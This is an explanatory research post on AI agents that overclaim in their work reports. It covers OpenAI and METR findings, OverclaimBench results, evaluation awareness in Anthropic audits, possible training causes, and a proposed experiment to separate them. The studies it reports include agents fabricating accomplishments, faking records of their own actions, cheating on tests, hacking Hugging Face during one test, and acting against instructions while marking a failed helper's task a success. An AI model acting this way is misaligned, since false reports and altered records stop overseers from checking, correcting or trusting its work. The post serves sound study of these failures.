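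In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered other misbehaviour besides overclaiming, so Astra could have improved in other ways and still exaggerated as often as Sol.

Smyth and colleagues note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also found agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contained clear evidence that agents had faked records of their own actions. But that rate comes from one unusual incident, and the agents expected the scorer to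 inspect their transcripts. Faked records matter for the other studies because a report can be checked against a record only if the agent can't alter the record.

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, so its audit results could be too favourable. OverclaimBench used ordinary-sounding requests to reduce this problem, but its agents may still have recognised the test.

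### Why agents might overclaim

None of these studies shows that approval-based training causes overclaiming. It could if raters see only the final report, because "I read all 240 proofs" sounds better than "I read 74 of them". The audits of reward models and the training experiments make this plausible. Smyth and colleagues suggest it as one explanation, but they tested only models that were already trained.

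Rewards from automatic tests could have the same effect if the tests don't score an agent's claims about how much it checked. The training tasks might also be so easy that agents always finish them, which would make "I checked everything" true every time. A model could then learn to say it without learning that it has to check first. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. That is evidence that rewards matter, but such attempts could fool either a human rater or a weak automatic test.

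OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Nobody tested versions of these models without the training, so it may still have helped. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to having skipped part of a possible task.

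Models could also have picked up the habit before any of this training, when they learned to predict human writing. People who write a review usually imply they have read the material, so an agent may use the same wording simply because reviews tend to contain it.

Finally, an agent may lose track of what it has done. It might see a list of file names and later treat the files as read, or trust a helper's claim to have finished. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single flawed proof. In some of its reports, the model restated the faulty step correctly and then approved it, as if it had recognised a familiar argument without checking the text.

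Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have read everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Simple miscounting doesn't fit this result well, because it should produce more false claims when an agent has missed only a few files. But an agent that didn't track what it had read could produce the same pattern. In at least one of the real coding sessions, the agent seemed to know its report was false. It noticed that a helper had failed, did the work itself against its instructions, and recorded the helper's task as a success.

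To separate these causes, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same tasks. Raters would score the first copy on its final report alone, and the second on its report plus a record of every step. Automatic tests that ignored the report would score the third. If only the first copy began to overclaim more than the original model, the likely cause would be approval from raters who couldn't check its work. The researchers could also ask each copy, separately from its report, which files it had opened. A copy that gave the right list after claiming to have read everything can't have lost track of what it read, but one that gave the wrong list might have lost track or might be repeating its exaggeration.
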